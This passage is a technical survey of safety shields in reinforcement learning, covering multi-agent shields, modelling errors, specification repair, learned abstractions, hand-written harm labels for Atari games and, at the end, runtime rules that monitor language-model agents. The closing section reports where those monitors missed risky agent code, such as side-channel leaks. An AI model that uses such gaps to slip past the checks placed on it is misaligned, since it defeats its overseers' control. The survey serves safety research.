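Brorholt and colleagues analyse an abstract version of this case, in which each of two agents sees only its own position. If a position counts as safe whenever some joint state containing it is safe, both agents may drive onto the bridge, and it collapses. If a position counts as safe only when every joint state containing it is safe, neither agent may ever cross. The second rule is sound, and local shields have to use it unless the agents can agree on how to behave. For example, if one agent guarantees to wait, the other can cross safely.

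This also means there is no single best pair of local shields. For one agent, an action is safe if any correct shield allows it. For the bridge, one correct pair of shields lets the first vehicle cross while the second waits, and another does the reverse. A pair that allowed every action allowed by either of these would let both vehicles cross at the same time.

The obvious remedy is a single, centralised shield for all agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) builds one by solving the safety game with joint actions, which contain one action for each agent. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it, changing as few agents' actions as possible. In four grid maps with two robots each, the shield prevented all collisions. Raising the penalty for collisions was no substitute, because with one standard learning algorithm,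 a high penalty led robots in two of the maps to stop pursuing their targets.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the researchers could not compute a centralised shield for more than two robots in these maps. Factored shielding instead assigns each shield to an area, such as a block of 3 by 3 cells. A robot can cross a border only if one shield lets it leave and the next lets it enter. Otherwise, it stays where it is. In two tasks with four robots in a different environment, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in the first task and 14,419 in the second, although the unshielded robots earned more reward in the second task.

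Factored shielding relies on a safe default action. A robot that can stand still can always wait at the border, but a car at speed 4 cannot, so the shield on the near side would have to account for a refused crossing several steps in advance. Brorholt and colleagues add that the method saves little computation if many agents meet in the same place.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues give every agent its own shield and let the shields rely on each other's guarantees, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. The designer writes the joint safety property as $\phi = \phi_1 \cap \dots \cap \phi_n$, where agent $i$ is responsible for $\phi_i$. The shield for agent $i$ then has to enforce $\phi_i$ only in a model where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_{i-1}$ already hold. The first guarantee holds unconditionally, the second depends only on the first, and so on, so all the guarantees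 hold together. The agents coordinate while the designer computes the shields and do not need to communicate afterwards.

The order matters because circular promises are worthless. If each vehicle at the bridge assumes that the other will wait, both cross.

In the column of ten cars from the earlier discussion of worst-case play, the danger comes from behind, so the order starts with the rearmost car. Computing separate shields is much faster than computing a centralised one. For three cars, two of them controlled, the researchers had computed less than 3 per cent of a centralised shield after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum distance between cars from 200 to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

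The other example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each of which observes only the level of its own tank and a clock. Unit 9 must never run empty, but its outside supplier cannot always meet the demand, so a shield for unit 9 alone cannot prevent this. If the units that feed it are guaranteed not to run empty either, such a shield exists. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

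Separate shields also allowed the agents to be trained one after another, each on a small problem. In the column of cars, where the cost measures the distance that drivers leave to the car in front, this method reached a cost of 26,435. A single policy for all the cars hardly improved on random driving, which had a cost of 71,871. An unshielded method, MAPPO, reached 16,854 in its best run, but its cars did so by driving very close together and risking a crash.

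The designer has to find the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art, and the agents' dependencies must not form a circle. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents instead learn to choose among contracts. Each contract is a set of mutual promises that has already passed a safety check. For the bridge, the two contracts would be the two orders of crossing, and the agents could learn which one earns more reward without trying an unsafe combination.

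The same paper also describes a way to turn a centralised shield into local ones. The method starts from one joint action known to be safe, such as both vehicles waiting, and adds actions to each agent's list as long as every resulting combination stays safe. The vehicle whose list is expanded first gets the right to cross. Each agent must also be able to tell the shield's state from its own observations, so the method depends on how much each agent can observe. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses multiple agents and partial information together.

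## Where knowledge of the possible continuations comes from

Whether a state is winning depends on what can follow it, so a shield needs a list of the moves the environment can make. The description of the car example provided this list by stating that a moving car advances by its speed, plus one cell if a gust comes. The designer of a real shield has to write the list or estimate it from data, and any errors in it carry over to the shield.

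### Missing and superfluous transitions

Alshiekh and colleagues require a model that accepts every run the real environment can produce, though it may accept other runs too. This model, called an abstraction, is an automaton that reads the observations and actions of a run, where $f\colon S \to L$ maps each state of the real environment to what the shield observes. The automaton accepts a run if it stays in its safe states $F_\mathcal{M}$ throughout. It needs no probabilities, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

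Leaving out a single transition can make a losing state look winning. When gusts are possible, $(9,4)$ is losing. Braking there leads to $(6,3)$, which is winning, or, with a gust, to $(5,3)$. From $(5,3)$, two more gusts would push the car over the edge. Suppose the model lacks only the transition to $(5,3)$. In the model, braking in $(9,4)$ then always leads to a winning state, so the deletion algorithm keeps $(9,4)$. The error also spreads to earlier states. In $(14,4)$, holding speed leads to $(10,4)$ or, with a gust, to $(9,4)$, so the faulty shield allows an action that the correct shield forbids. The losing state $(14,5)$ also looks winning.

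A superfluous transition can make the shield block a harmless action. Suppose the model allows a gust to push the car two cells when it holds speed in $(15,4)$, although no real gust is that strong. The model then predicts that the car may land in $(9,4)$, so the shield forbids holding speed. In reality the car would reach $(10,4)$ at worst and could still stop.

Missing transitions can make a shield unsafe, while superfluous ones only reduce reward. An abstraction by definition has no missing transitions, but that is not enough to make a shield useful. An automaton that accepts every sequence is an abstraction of every environment, but in it the car can go over the edge at any moment, so no state is winning. Verifying by testing that no transitions are missing is also hard. A test drive can reveal a missing transition by producing it, but no number of drives without gusts proves that gusts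 are impossible.

### When the environment departs from the model

In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the system wins as soon as the environment does something the abstraction excludes. Otherwise the environment could win every game by making an impossible move. The safety guarantee therefore no longer holds once the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, but it is not weakened if the abstraction includes transitions that never occur.

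This clause also determines what the shield does afterwards. The agent wins from the paradise state whatever it does, and the shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, so it now allows all actions. Suppose the car is 40 cells from the cliff when a gust pushes it two cells instead of one. The car still has plenty of room, but a shield that follows the construction exactly would now let it drive over the edge. A sensible implementation would look up the car's new position and speed in $W$ and continue from there. However, no proof covers this fix, because the designer computed $W$ from rules that have just turned out to be wrong.

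Sometimes the first event that violates the model is enough to cause harm. The state $(3,2)$ is winning if gusts push the car by at most one cell, but a two-cell gust there pushes the car over the edge even if it brakes.

### Repairing the assumptions

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, respond to a broken assumption by building a new shield. They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of linear temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment ($e$) from guarantees that the system must give ($s$):

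$$\Big(\theta^e \land G\rho^e \land \bigwedge_i GF J_i^e\Big) \to \Big(\theta^s \land G\rho^s \land \bigwedge_j GF J_j^s\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ describes the start of a run, $\rho$ contains rules for each step, and $GF J$ means that $J$ happens again and again. These recurring goals are liveness properties. The shield keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer achieve them, but does not force the agent to achieve them. Computing a controller takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for full temporal logic. As in the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, if an assumption is broken, the system no longer has to meet any of its requirements, because an implication with a false left side is true.

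One of their examples is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite:

$$G(\mathit{highwater} \to X\,\mathit{pump}), \qquad G(\mathit{methane} \to X\,\neg\mathit{pump}).$$

The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off in the next step, which is impossible. The repair works as follows:

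1. A monitor checks each step against the assumptions. If one fails, the system pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit the observed run.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether some strategy can still meet the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool returns a strategy with which the environment would defeat the system, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees too.

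In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable, that its assumptions fit the observed run, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stronger than before. They conclude that the current state is winning under the new specification, so the agent can continue. This does not follow from these properties, because a specification is realizable if a strategy exists from the start of a run, not necessarily from the current state. For example, a shield designed for still air lets the car enter $(7,4)$. If the first gust comes while the car is braking there, the car lands in $(3,3)$ and can no longer stop. A specification that allows gusts is still realizable for a car that starts parked, so the repair could leave the guarantee unchanged even though this car cannot meet it.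 The conclusion would hold if the tool also checked that the current state is winning.

The researchers trained the agents while the assumptions held, then evaluated them with an assumption broken. The table shows results for the mine. "Success" means meeting the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the original ones.

| Controller | Reward in evaluation | Success in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
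| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, static shield that lets actions through when none is allowed | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The repairing shield restored compliance with only slightly less reward than the static shield, but it still needed human knowledge. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted to require that high water always eventually recede. This was unrealizable because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off, so they had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane would keep recurring.

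In *Seaquest*, the original specification assumed that the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step under water. During evaluation, it lost oxygen twice as fast once the supply had fallen to a certain level. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and weakened the goals of reaching divers only where those goals had become impossible. With the repairing shield, the agent met the repaired guarantees in every evaluation run, while the static shield built from the original specification always failed. A shield built in advance from the repaired specification also succeeded every time. Its average score was 75.6, against 58.8 for the repairing shield, though both averages varied widely between training runs.

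In both tests, there was still time to react after the assumption failed. High water and methane together do not destroy the mine, and a submarine that loses oxygen faster than expected still has some left. But a car hit by a gust in $(7,4)$ cannot pause for a repair.

### Two environments that look the same

A shield that starts with no knowledge cannot learn everything it needs without ever allowing harm. Suppose two cars have behaved identically in every test, and each has a lever that nobody has pulled. In one car the lever sounds the horn, and in the other it permanently disables the brakes while the car is rolling towards a cliff. The shield can learn which car it is in only by allowing the lever to be pulled, which in the second car causes the harm it is supposed to prevent.

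1. Two environments are possible that agree on everything observed so far.
2. An untried action is harmless in one of them and makes harm unavoidable in the other.
3. The shield's verdict depends only on what it has observed.

The shield must therefore treat the lever the same way in both cars. Allowing it permits a crash in the second car, and forbidding it blocks a harmless action in the first. Forbidding every untried action also fails, because at the start every action is untried, including doing nothing, so the agent would have no permitted action.

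Alshiekh and colleagues use the second environment in their minimal-interference proof for a similar purpose. They also cite earlier work for the view that only external knowledge can prevent an exploring agent from ever visiting undesirable states.

If a shield is randomized to get around the third premise and allows the lever with probability $p$, an agent that tries to pull the lever crashes the second car with probability $p$. Giving the shield the car's manual would work, because the verdict would then depend on more than observations, but the manual is prior knowledge.

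The first premise fails if the shield has information that rules out some environments. For example, if a lever is known to have the same effect at every speed, pulling it in a parked car shows what it would do in a moving one. An emulator, like the one Giacobbe and colleagues used for Atari games, lets the shield test the lever without risking the real car. Both cases rely on information that did not come from the agent's experience, so they support the conclusion.

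The second premise depends on the kind of harm. In some environments no single action is fatal, or there is always enough warning to avoid harm, but the designer has to know this in advance. If the agent can survive harm, it can learn from it, and the argument does not rule out a shield that allows a few violations and then prevents the rest. A designer might also accept the risk in the belief that only one lever in a thousand is dangerous, but that belief needs a source too.

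The argument shows that some prior knowledge is necessary, but not that a complete model is. Knowing a single harmless action can be enough for safety. For example, a shield can keep a car parked forever using only the fact that a parked car stays where it is. The agent needs the rest of the model to do anything useful.

### A list of forbidden actions instead of a model

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, claim that their shield needs neither a model nor knowledge of the environment's dynamics. They build on the idea of a non-permissible action, one that cannot lead to the best possible return. They assume that every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward, and conclude that unsafe actions are non-permissible too. The user lists such actions for certain states, and the shield looks up each proposed action in the list, so it never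 has to predict the next state.

The user has to predict what an action will do. In the lane-keeping task, the list forbids steering towards the nearer edge once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to that edge. To write this rule, the user must know that steering left moves the car left. The user could not write a correct rule for the unpulled lever without finding out what the lever does. The method therefore needs no explicit transition function, but the two-environments argument still applies to it.

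Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that users must supply basic safety information, and say they aim to reduce the work this takes. Their lists are short and deliberately incomplete, and they expect the agent to generalise from them. They also restrict their analysis to deterministic environments. They concede that shields "can only guarantee safety for a single step", and give the example of a vehicle that turns too late. This is true of their shield, but a shield built from $W$ avoids the problem by planning ahead. To achieve the same with a list, the user would have to forbid accelerating in $(10,4)$, which requires already knowing the braking distances.

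In the experiments, the lists sped up learning. In the cart-pole task, the shielded agent found the best policy within 200 episodes, while an unshielded one had not converged after 500. In the video game *FlappyBird*, the corresponding numbers were 1,550 and 1,750 episodes. But the shielded agents still failed early in training, so the results are not evidence of a safety guarantee.

### Automata learned from experience

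In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), the shield learns its abstraction while the agent learns its task. An algorithm arranges all runs so far in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations do not contradict each other, which produces a small automaton. If an action caused a crash at one point, the shield forbids it there and at every point merged with it, even where the agent has never tried that action.

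With little data there are few contradictions, so the standard algorithm merges points that have nothing in common, and the shield forbids harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a sufficiently long recorded continuation. They also treat every untried action as safe, because the agent could not explore otherwise, so their shield would let the agent pull the lever.

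The method needs no model in advance, but it assumes that the shield can observe the environment's moves, such as whether a gust came, and that the agent's and environment's moves together determine the outcome. Safety is guaranteed only once the learned automaton has become an abstraction of the real system. This happens eventually if the agent tries all the actions the shield allows and its episodes are long enough to reach every state.

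Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. In every task, the shielded agents had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing task, they had about 77 per cent fewer than agents without a shield, and about 70 per cent fewer than agents using a competing method that learns a model without merging. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The controllers trained with the shield there were also slightly worse, completing 73 per cent of test episodes safely, compared with 80 per cent for those trained without one. In a taxi task, the shield raised this share from 57 to 100 per cent. These reductions in undesired behaviour are useful, but the shield can prevent harm only after harm has occurred in training, so it cannot protect an agent that would not survive its first crash.

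### Estimated probabilities on a known graph

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) assumes the designer knows more at the start. The designer knows the graph of the environment (which transitions are possible) but not the transition probabilities. A shield needs those probabilities only if it is designed to allow some risk.

As the agent explores, the method counts transitions and estimates an interval for each transition probability. It periodically computes a new shield from these estimates. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those whose estimated safety is close to the best available.

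Only one of the three estimation methods, which is not the default, gives intervals that contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence after a finite amount of data. Even with exact intervals, the agent would not be safe during training, because it ignores the shield and picks a random action in 5 per cent of steps. The chance of at least one such step in a 20-step episode is about 64 per cent. The researchers chose this rule because a strict shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has hardly tried. When they limited random exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones after the shield had found an acceptable route, so it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

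The researchers trained 100 agents for each setting, with a risk limit of 5 per cent and a lookahead of 100 steps. In an environment where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the trained agents crashed in 3.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.2 per cent without a shield and 4.5 per cent with a shield given the true probabilities. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and came to harm in 40.1 per cent of episodes, but with a lookahead of 100 steps it always chose the safe one.

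The method did worse in a task where an aircraft must keep its distance from another plane. The final policies failed in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the 5 per cent limit. The researchers explain that the agent first finds a mediocre route and uses it so often that its intervals become narrow. Other routes still have wide intervals and look riskier under worst-case assumptions, so the shield keeps the agent on the first route even if a safer one exists. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the failure rate to 12.9 per cent. Caution about untried actions can therefore make an agent less safe if the actions it already knows carry some risk.

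### Invariant sets from data

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (April 2026) does not require a known graph, but it does assume a particular form for the dynamics. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads into a set of states $Y$ must be a sum of $d$ products:

$$P(s,a)(Y) = \phi_1(s,a)\,\nu_1(Y) + \dots + \phi_d(s,a)\,\nu_d(Y).$$

The designer supplies the features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, numerical descriptions of the state and action, and the method estimates the effects of the unknown $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_d$ from data. These unknowns are the same for every state and action, so what the agent observes in one state provides information about others. This assumption excludes many pairs of environments that would otherwise look the same. The designer must also provide an initial set of states and actions that keep the system inside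 that set with high probability.

The method looks for a larger set from which some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If the dynamics are known, one could find this set by repeatedly deleting states that don't meet the condition. If they are unknown, the algorithm replaces the true probability with an estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. Where data are scarce, the margin is large and the algorithm deletes the state. It therefore treats untried actions as unsafe unless the features link them to known ones. Waga and colleagues made the opposite choice.

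The statistical guarantee applies to a set fixed before the data were collected. A set chosen using the same data may look safe only because those data happened to favour it. The researchers therefore use one dataset to propose a set and a fresh, independent one to certify it, and every later update needs another fresh dataset. The theorem assumes the data are already available, so it does not guarantee that collecting them is safe. The researchers describe the version that keeps updating during learning as a practical template motivated by the theory.

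A certificate for $N$ steps also gives a weaker guarantee when the agent runs for longer. With $N = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, for example, the probability of staying in the set for 4,000 steps is guaranteed only to be at least about 2 per cent.

The experiment used a version of the mountain-car task in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. Two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, each trained in 30 runs with the shield and 30 without it. For both algorithms, all 30 shielded runs stayed within the range throughout training, compared with 9 of the 30 unshielded runs. With the shield, the number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for DQN but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA, probably because the shield prevented some of the fast movements that the climb requires.

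These results are better than the theory can explain, because the mountain car does not satisfy the assumption about the dynamics. The car moves deterministically, so its probability of landing in a given region jumps between 0 and 1 as the starting position changes. The assumed form has smooth features and allows only gradual change. The researchers describe this form as a compromise and do not claim that physical systems literally have it. The certificate therefore does not apply to this car, although the shield worked in all 30 runs of each algorithm.

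## Stating harm for environments that resist formal description

A designer could have an exact model of an environment, with every transition and its probability, and still not know which of its states are harmful. That information has to come from elsewhere, and supplying it involves three tasks:

- deciding which outcomes count as harm
- expressing that decision as a labelling function or a formula
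- recognising those outcomes from what the system can observe

Nobody disputes that the car going over the cliff is harm, the short formula $G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ forbids it, and the car's position shows whether it has happened. In most environments, it is harder to agree on what counts as harm, to express it in a formula, or to detect it.

In an example from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), the hard part is deciding what to allow. A software agent that changes medication doses on its own may be unacceptable in a hospital with strict human oversight but acceptable in a research laboratory that wants to speed up its trials. The drug has the same effects in both places, so a better model of the drug would not determine whether to allow the agent to change doses.

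Harm can be hard to define formally even when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, writes that people understand safety intuitively, as in "never collide", but that specifying it formally is often tedious. Road safety also includes many traffic rules. Even if avoiding collisions were the only aim, a loose definition might let a program verify only trivial actions as safe, such as standing still at an urban intersection. A rule against all contact with other vehicles would make even standing still unsafe, because another driver can hit a stationary car.

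Recognition can fail even when the other two tasks are done. A driver knows what a pedestrian is, but a car's computer has to infer from camera images whether one is present.

### Forty-three properties for Atari games

Giacobbe and colleagues faced all three tasks in the study that introduced their bounded-prescience shield. They wrote 43 safety properties by hand for 30 Atari games (31 in their introduction). They call the choice of properties highly subjective and justify it only by their belief that a highly reliable agent should satisfy all of them at all times.

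Some of the properties describe obvious mishaps. Losing a life is unsafe in every game that counts lives, and in *Freeway* a duck must avoid the cars. Others are more debatable. One property for *Bowling* forbids missing all the pins, and another, "no-strike", labels every failure to score a strike as unsafe. A labelling function can mark any set of states as unsafe, so the mathematics does not distinguish danger from imperfect performance.

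The obvious place to look for the labels is the console's memory, because its 128 bytes, together with some registers and timers, determine how the game continues. But the researchers found it difficult to interpret these bytes correctly, even for simple properties. They could simulate every continuation exactly and still had no easy way to tell from the memory whether a gun had overheated. They therefore based the labels on the history of actions, screen images, lives and rewards, in three ways:

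- A label based on the life counter marks a state unsafe if the player has fewer lives than in the previous state.
- A label based on the score adds up points. In *Boxing*, the opponent knocks the player out with 100 hits, and the player cannot lose points in any other way, so a state is unsafe once the losses reach 100.
- A label based on pixels checks for certain colours at certain places on the screen, or tracks the position of objects.

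Lives and score are easy to use because the standard software for training Atari agents already reads them from two fixed memory addresses. But different events can change them in the same way. In *Assault*, the player loses a life when the gun overheats and also when an enemy laser hits. Avoiding the laser is much harder than holding fire, so the researchers wanted a separate property for overheating, which they had to detect from the heat bar on the screen. They report that pixel labels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes, even though the graphics of these games are very simple.

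### Seven agents against the library

Giacobbe and colleagues then tested seven trained agents from five learning algorithms against all 43 properties. An agent satisfied a property only if it entered no unsafe state in 30 games with different starting positions. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 (about 24 per cent) passed. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, satisfied the same 4, and differed on the other 15.

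In most combinations of agent and property, the agent either satisfied the property in all 30 games or violated it in all 30. More than half of the properties were violated by every agent, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time and that violations are relatively rare.

The researchers call a property minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10 per cent of the human reference score, such as hitting at least one pin in *Bowling*. Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were minimal, which makes sense because an agent that violates them earns almost no reward and has a strong incentive to improve.

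The other group is the shallow properties, whose violations an agent can still prevent within the last 10 frames. In *DoubleDunk*, a basketball game, a player who is about to step out of bounds can move the other way. These properties should be easy to satisfy, but at least one agent violated each of three of them, and every agent let the gun in *Assault* overheat. Safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69 across all properties, so maximising the score taught the agents some safe behaviour, but far from all of it. The researchers' shield later removed many violations but raised the average reward only marginally. They take this to suggest that ordinary training had not prevented the violations because the agents had little to gain from avoiding them.

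Minimal and shallow properties overlap only partly. In *Bowling*, the rule against missing all the pins is minimal but not shallow, because the bad throw comes long before the miss. The label marks when the harm becomes visible, which may be long after the agent could have prevented it. In *Assault*, the harm becomes visible almost as soon as it can no longer be prevented, so a shield needs little more than the label. A designer could label bad throws in *Bowling* as unsafe, but would then have to work out which throws miss, which is a question about the game's dynamics rather than about harm.

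### Different rules for the same submarine

The choice of specification can vary widely for *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues used two rules: the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface while it has enough oxygen but has not yet collected a diver. Their shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator's state, while the agent saw only the screen. Reading three quantities was manageable for one game, but Giacobbe and colleagues needed labels for 30 games.

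In their 2023 study of approximate shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli used a more elaborate formula:

$$\big(\mathit{surface} \to (\mathit{diver} \land \mathit{low}) \lor \mathit{verylow} \lor \mathit{sixdivers}\big) \land \neg\mathit{out} \land \neg\mathit{hit}.$$

Here *low* means an oxygen level below 16 and *verylow* means a level below 4. The submarine may surface only if it has a diver and its oxygen is low, if its oxygen is very low, or if it has six divers on board. It must also never run out of oxygen or be hit.

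The table compares these specifications with the simplest label, which marks the loss of a life.

| Event | Life counter | Rules of 2017 | Formula of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfacing with one diver and plenty of oxygen | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Surfacing with no diver and plenty of oxygen | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Surfacing with no diver and almost no oxygen | unsafe | safe | safe |
| An enemy hits the submarine | unsafe | safe | unsafe |

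Surfacing with one diver and plenty of oxygen earns points and refills the tank. Goodall and Belardinelli still label it unsafe because it makes the game unnecessarily harder, which is a judgement about strategy. They say that surfacing without a diver costs a life, yet their formula allows it when the oxygen is almost gone, presumably because waiting would be no better. The 2017 rules do not mention enemies, so an agent whose shield enforces them perfectly may still lose every life to sharks.

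In *RECREG*, the same two researchers used a rule that requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. If oxygen is still plentiful by the deadline, this rule can require a manoeuvre that their 2023 formula forbids. Each specification may suit its own experiment, but a low violation rate in *Seaquest* means little unless the reader knows which rule the researchers used.

### How a missed label spreads

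A designer may choose the right rule but still write a label that misses some violations. Suppose a program uses camera images to detect whether the car has gone over the cliff, but checks only the cell just beyond the edge, where $d = 0$. If a slow car lands in that cell, the program labels the state unsafe. A fast car can jump across the cell between two images. For example, from $(1,4)$, braking moves the car 3 cells, to $d = -2$, and the program doesn't detect the fall. The run then ends. If the designer labels the end of a run safe, as Giacobbe and colleagues did for their games, the fall is never labelled unsafe.

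The deletion algorithm now starts with a set that includes some states in which the car has fallen. In still air, every action from $(1,4)$ leads to one of these, so the algorithm keeps $(1,4)$ as winning. It also keeps $(4,4)$, because braking there leads to $(1,3)$, from which the car can jump across the monitored cell. The algorithm ends up keeping every state on the road.

| State | Correct verdict | Verdict with the faulty label | Actions that the faulty shield allows |
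|---|---|---|---|
| $(7,4)$ | winning | winning | brake, hold speed, accelerate |
| $(4,4)$ | losing | winning | brake, accelerate |
| $(3,4)$ | losing | winning | hold speed, accelerate |
| $(1,4)$ | losing | winning | brake, hold speed, accelerate |

In $(7,4)$, a correct shield would allow only braking, which is the driver's last chance to avoid going over the edge. The faulty shield allows any action there. In $(3,4)$, it forbids braking because a braking car would land exactly in the monitored cell, but it lets the driver accelerate over the edge.

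In general, labelling more states as safe can only enlarge the computed winning region, because the algorithm starts with a larger set and any state that had a safe reply still has one. Mislabelling safe states as unsafe can shrink the region. If a shadow on the road looks like the edge, the shield keeps the car away from it, and the agent loses reward or, if enough states are affected, has no permitted action.

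A missed label is hard to discover from the shield's own record. The proof of correctness still holds for the faulty label, since the run never enters a state that the program marks unsafe. A test that uses the same program will also find no violations. Giacobbe and colleagues used the same labelling method to guide their shield and to measure its success, so any violation that their pixel labels missed would have counted as safe behaviour. Checking a sample of the runs by eye would partly remedy this, because it does not depend on the labelling program.

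### Labels from examples and from people

Training a network to recognise harm can reduce the programming. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) assume that an expert has labelled the states, and they train a cost predictor on those labels. The target is 0 for a state labelled safe and a constant $C$ for one labelled unsafe. The predictor can then estimate the cost of simulated future states. Because its output is a number rather than a yes or no, the agent can spread its uncertainty about a violation over several consecutive states.

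This solves only part of the recognition problem. The training labels came from code written by Giacobbe and colleagues, so someone still had to decide what was harmful and how to detect it, and the network will tend to learn any systematic mistake in that code. Harm is also rare in the data. Without a shield, the agent in *Assault* committed a violation in only about one frame in 3,400. A predictor that labelled every frame safe would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate but useless to a shield, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a predictor.

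A person can judge immediately whether something is harmful, without writing a formula. Alshiekh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a teacher, usually a human, advises the learner when either of them considers it necessary to prevent a catastrophe. They see their shield as such a teacher, one that intervenes only when necessary. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues had a human watch the agent and block catastrophic actions, then trained a program to imitate the human's decisions and take over.

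Human judgement is most useful where people can recognise harm but cannot define it. Its main drawback is the time it takes. An Atari console shows 60 frames per second, so the 40 million frames on which Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent amount to about 185 hours of play. The person also has to slow the game down or intervene early, because for a shallow property the last chance to prevent a violation may be less than 10 frames, or a sixth of a second, away. In *Bowling*, the person has to predict a miss from the throw. A program that imitates the human, like a cost predictor, has few examples of rare harms to learn from.

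### Safeguards that need no model of the task

In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024), the designer writes the formal rule as a finite-state machine over high-level labels such as "lava" or "workbench", and needs no model of how the agent moves. The agent assigns these labels to what it observes, with some probability for each.

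The main example is a grid world inspired by the game *Minecraft*. At first, the agent must avoid all lava and all creepers, which are hostile creatures. A later safeguard allows it to cross lava once it has collected wood and taken it to a workbench to build a bridge. Another allows it to face a creeper once it has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table to make a sword. Whether lava is harmful depends on what the agent has already done, and the machine's state records that history, as the safety automaton did for the bomb rule.

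A safeguard penalizes the agent when the machine enters a state from which the run can no longer comply, whereas a shield blocks actions. Omi and colleagues state a theorem that, if a safe way to the goal exists, any penalty below the environment's ordinary rewards makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. This cannot be true in general. Suppose ordinary steps earn 0 and every step from the violation on earns $-1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation then loses the agent 100 points in total. The shortcut from the earlier example earns one extra point and ends in harm once in a thousand times, so it is still worth taking even though a risk-free route exists.

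The experiments test a more modest claim, that introducing the safeguards in stages reduces violations during learning. In the grid world, the agent moved in a random direction 5 per cent of the time. Over 10 runs, agents trained in stages earned about as much as agents without safeguards and committed far fewer violations. Agents given only the final, most permissive safeguard explored less of the rewarding areas and committed more violations than those trained in stages. In *ViZDoom*, a first-person shooter in which the agent sees only camera images, training in stages again led to the fewest violations of the methods tested but did not eliminate them.

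The method reduces the need for a model of the dynamics, but the researchers acknowledge that it requires knowing in advance which elements are unsafe and that the agent can detect them. If the agent does not recognise lava, the machine never receives the label and the agent is not penalised.

### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, typically calls to software tools that run code, send messages or transfer money. Its surroundings include files, websites and other people's replies, and nobody has a complete list of their states. Researchers therefore cannot compute a winning region for most such agents, so they write rules about the agent's calls and check whether it follows them while it runs.

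An *AgentSpec* rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a verified family member, the program asks the user for confirmation. It can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The check takes milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues tested rules of this kind in three domains. For agents that write and run code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent attempted to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these (79 per cent). The rate was 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 pass as harmless. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in one category, vulnerabilities that leak information through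 side channels. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test provides little evidence of how the rules would handle dangers they had not thought of.

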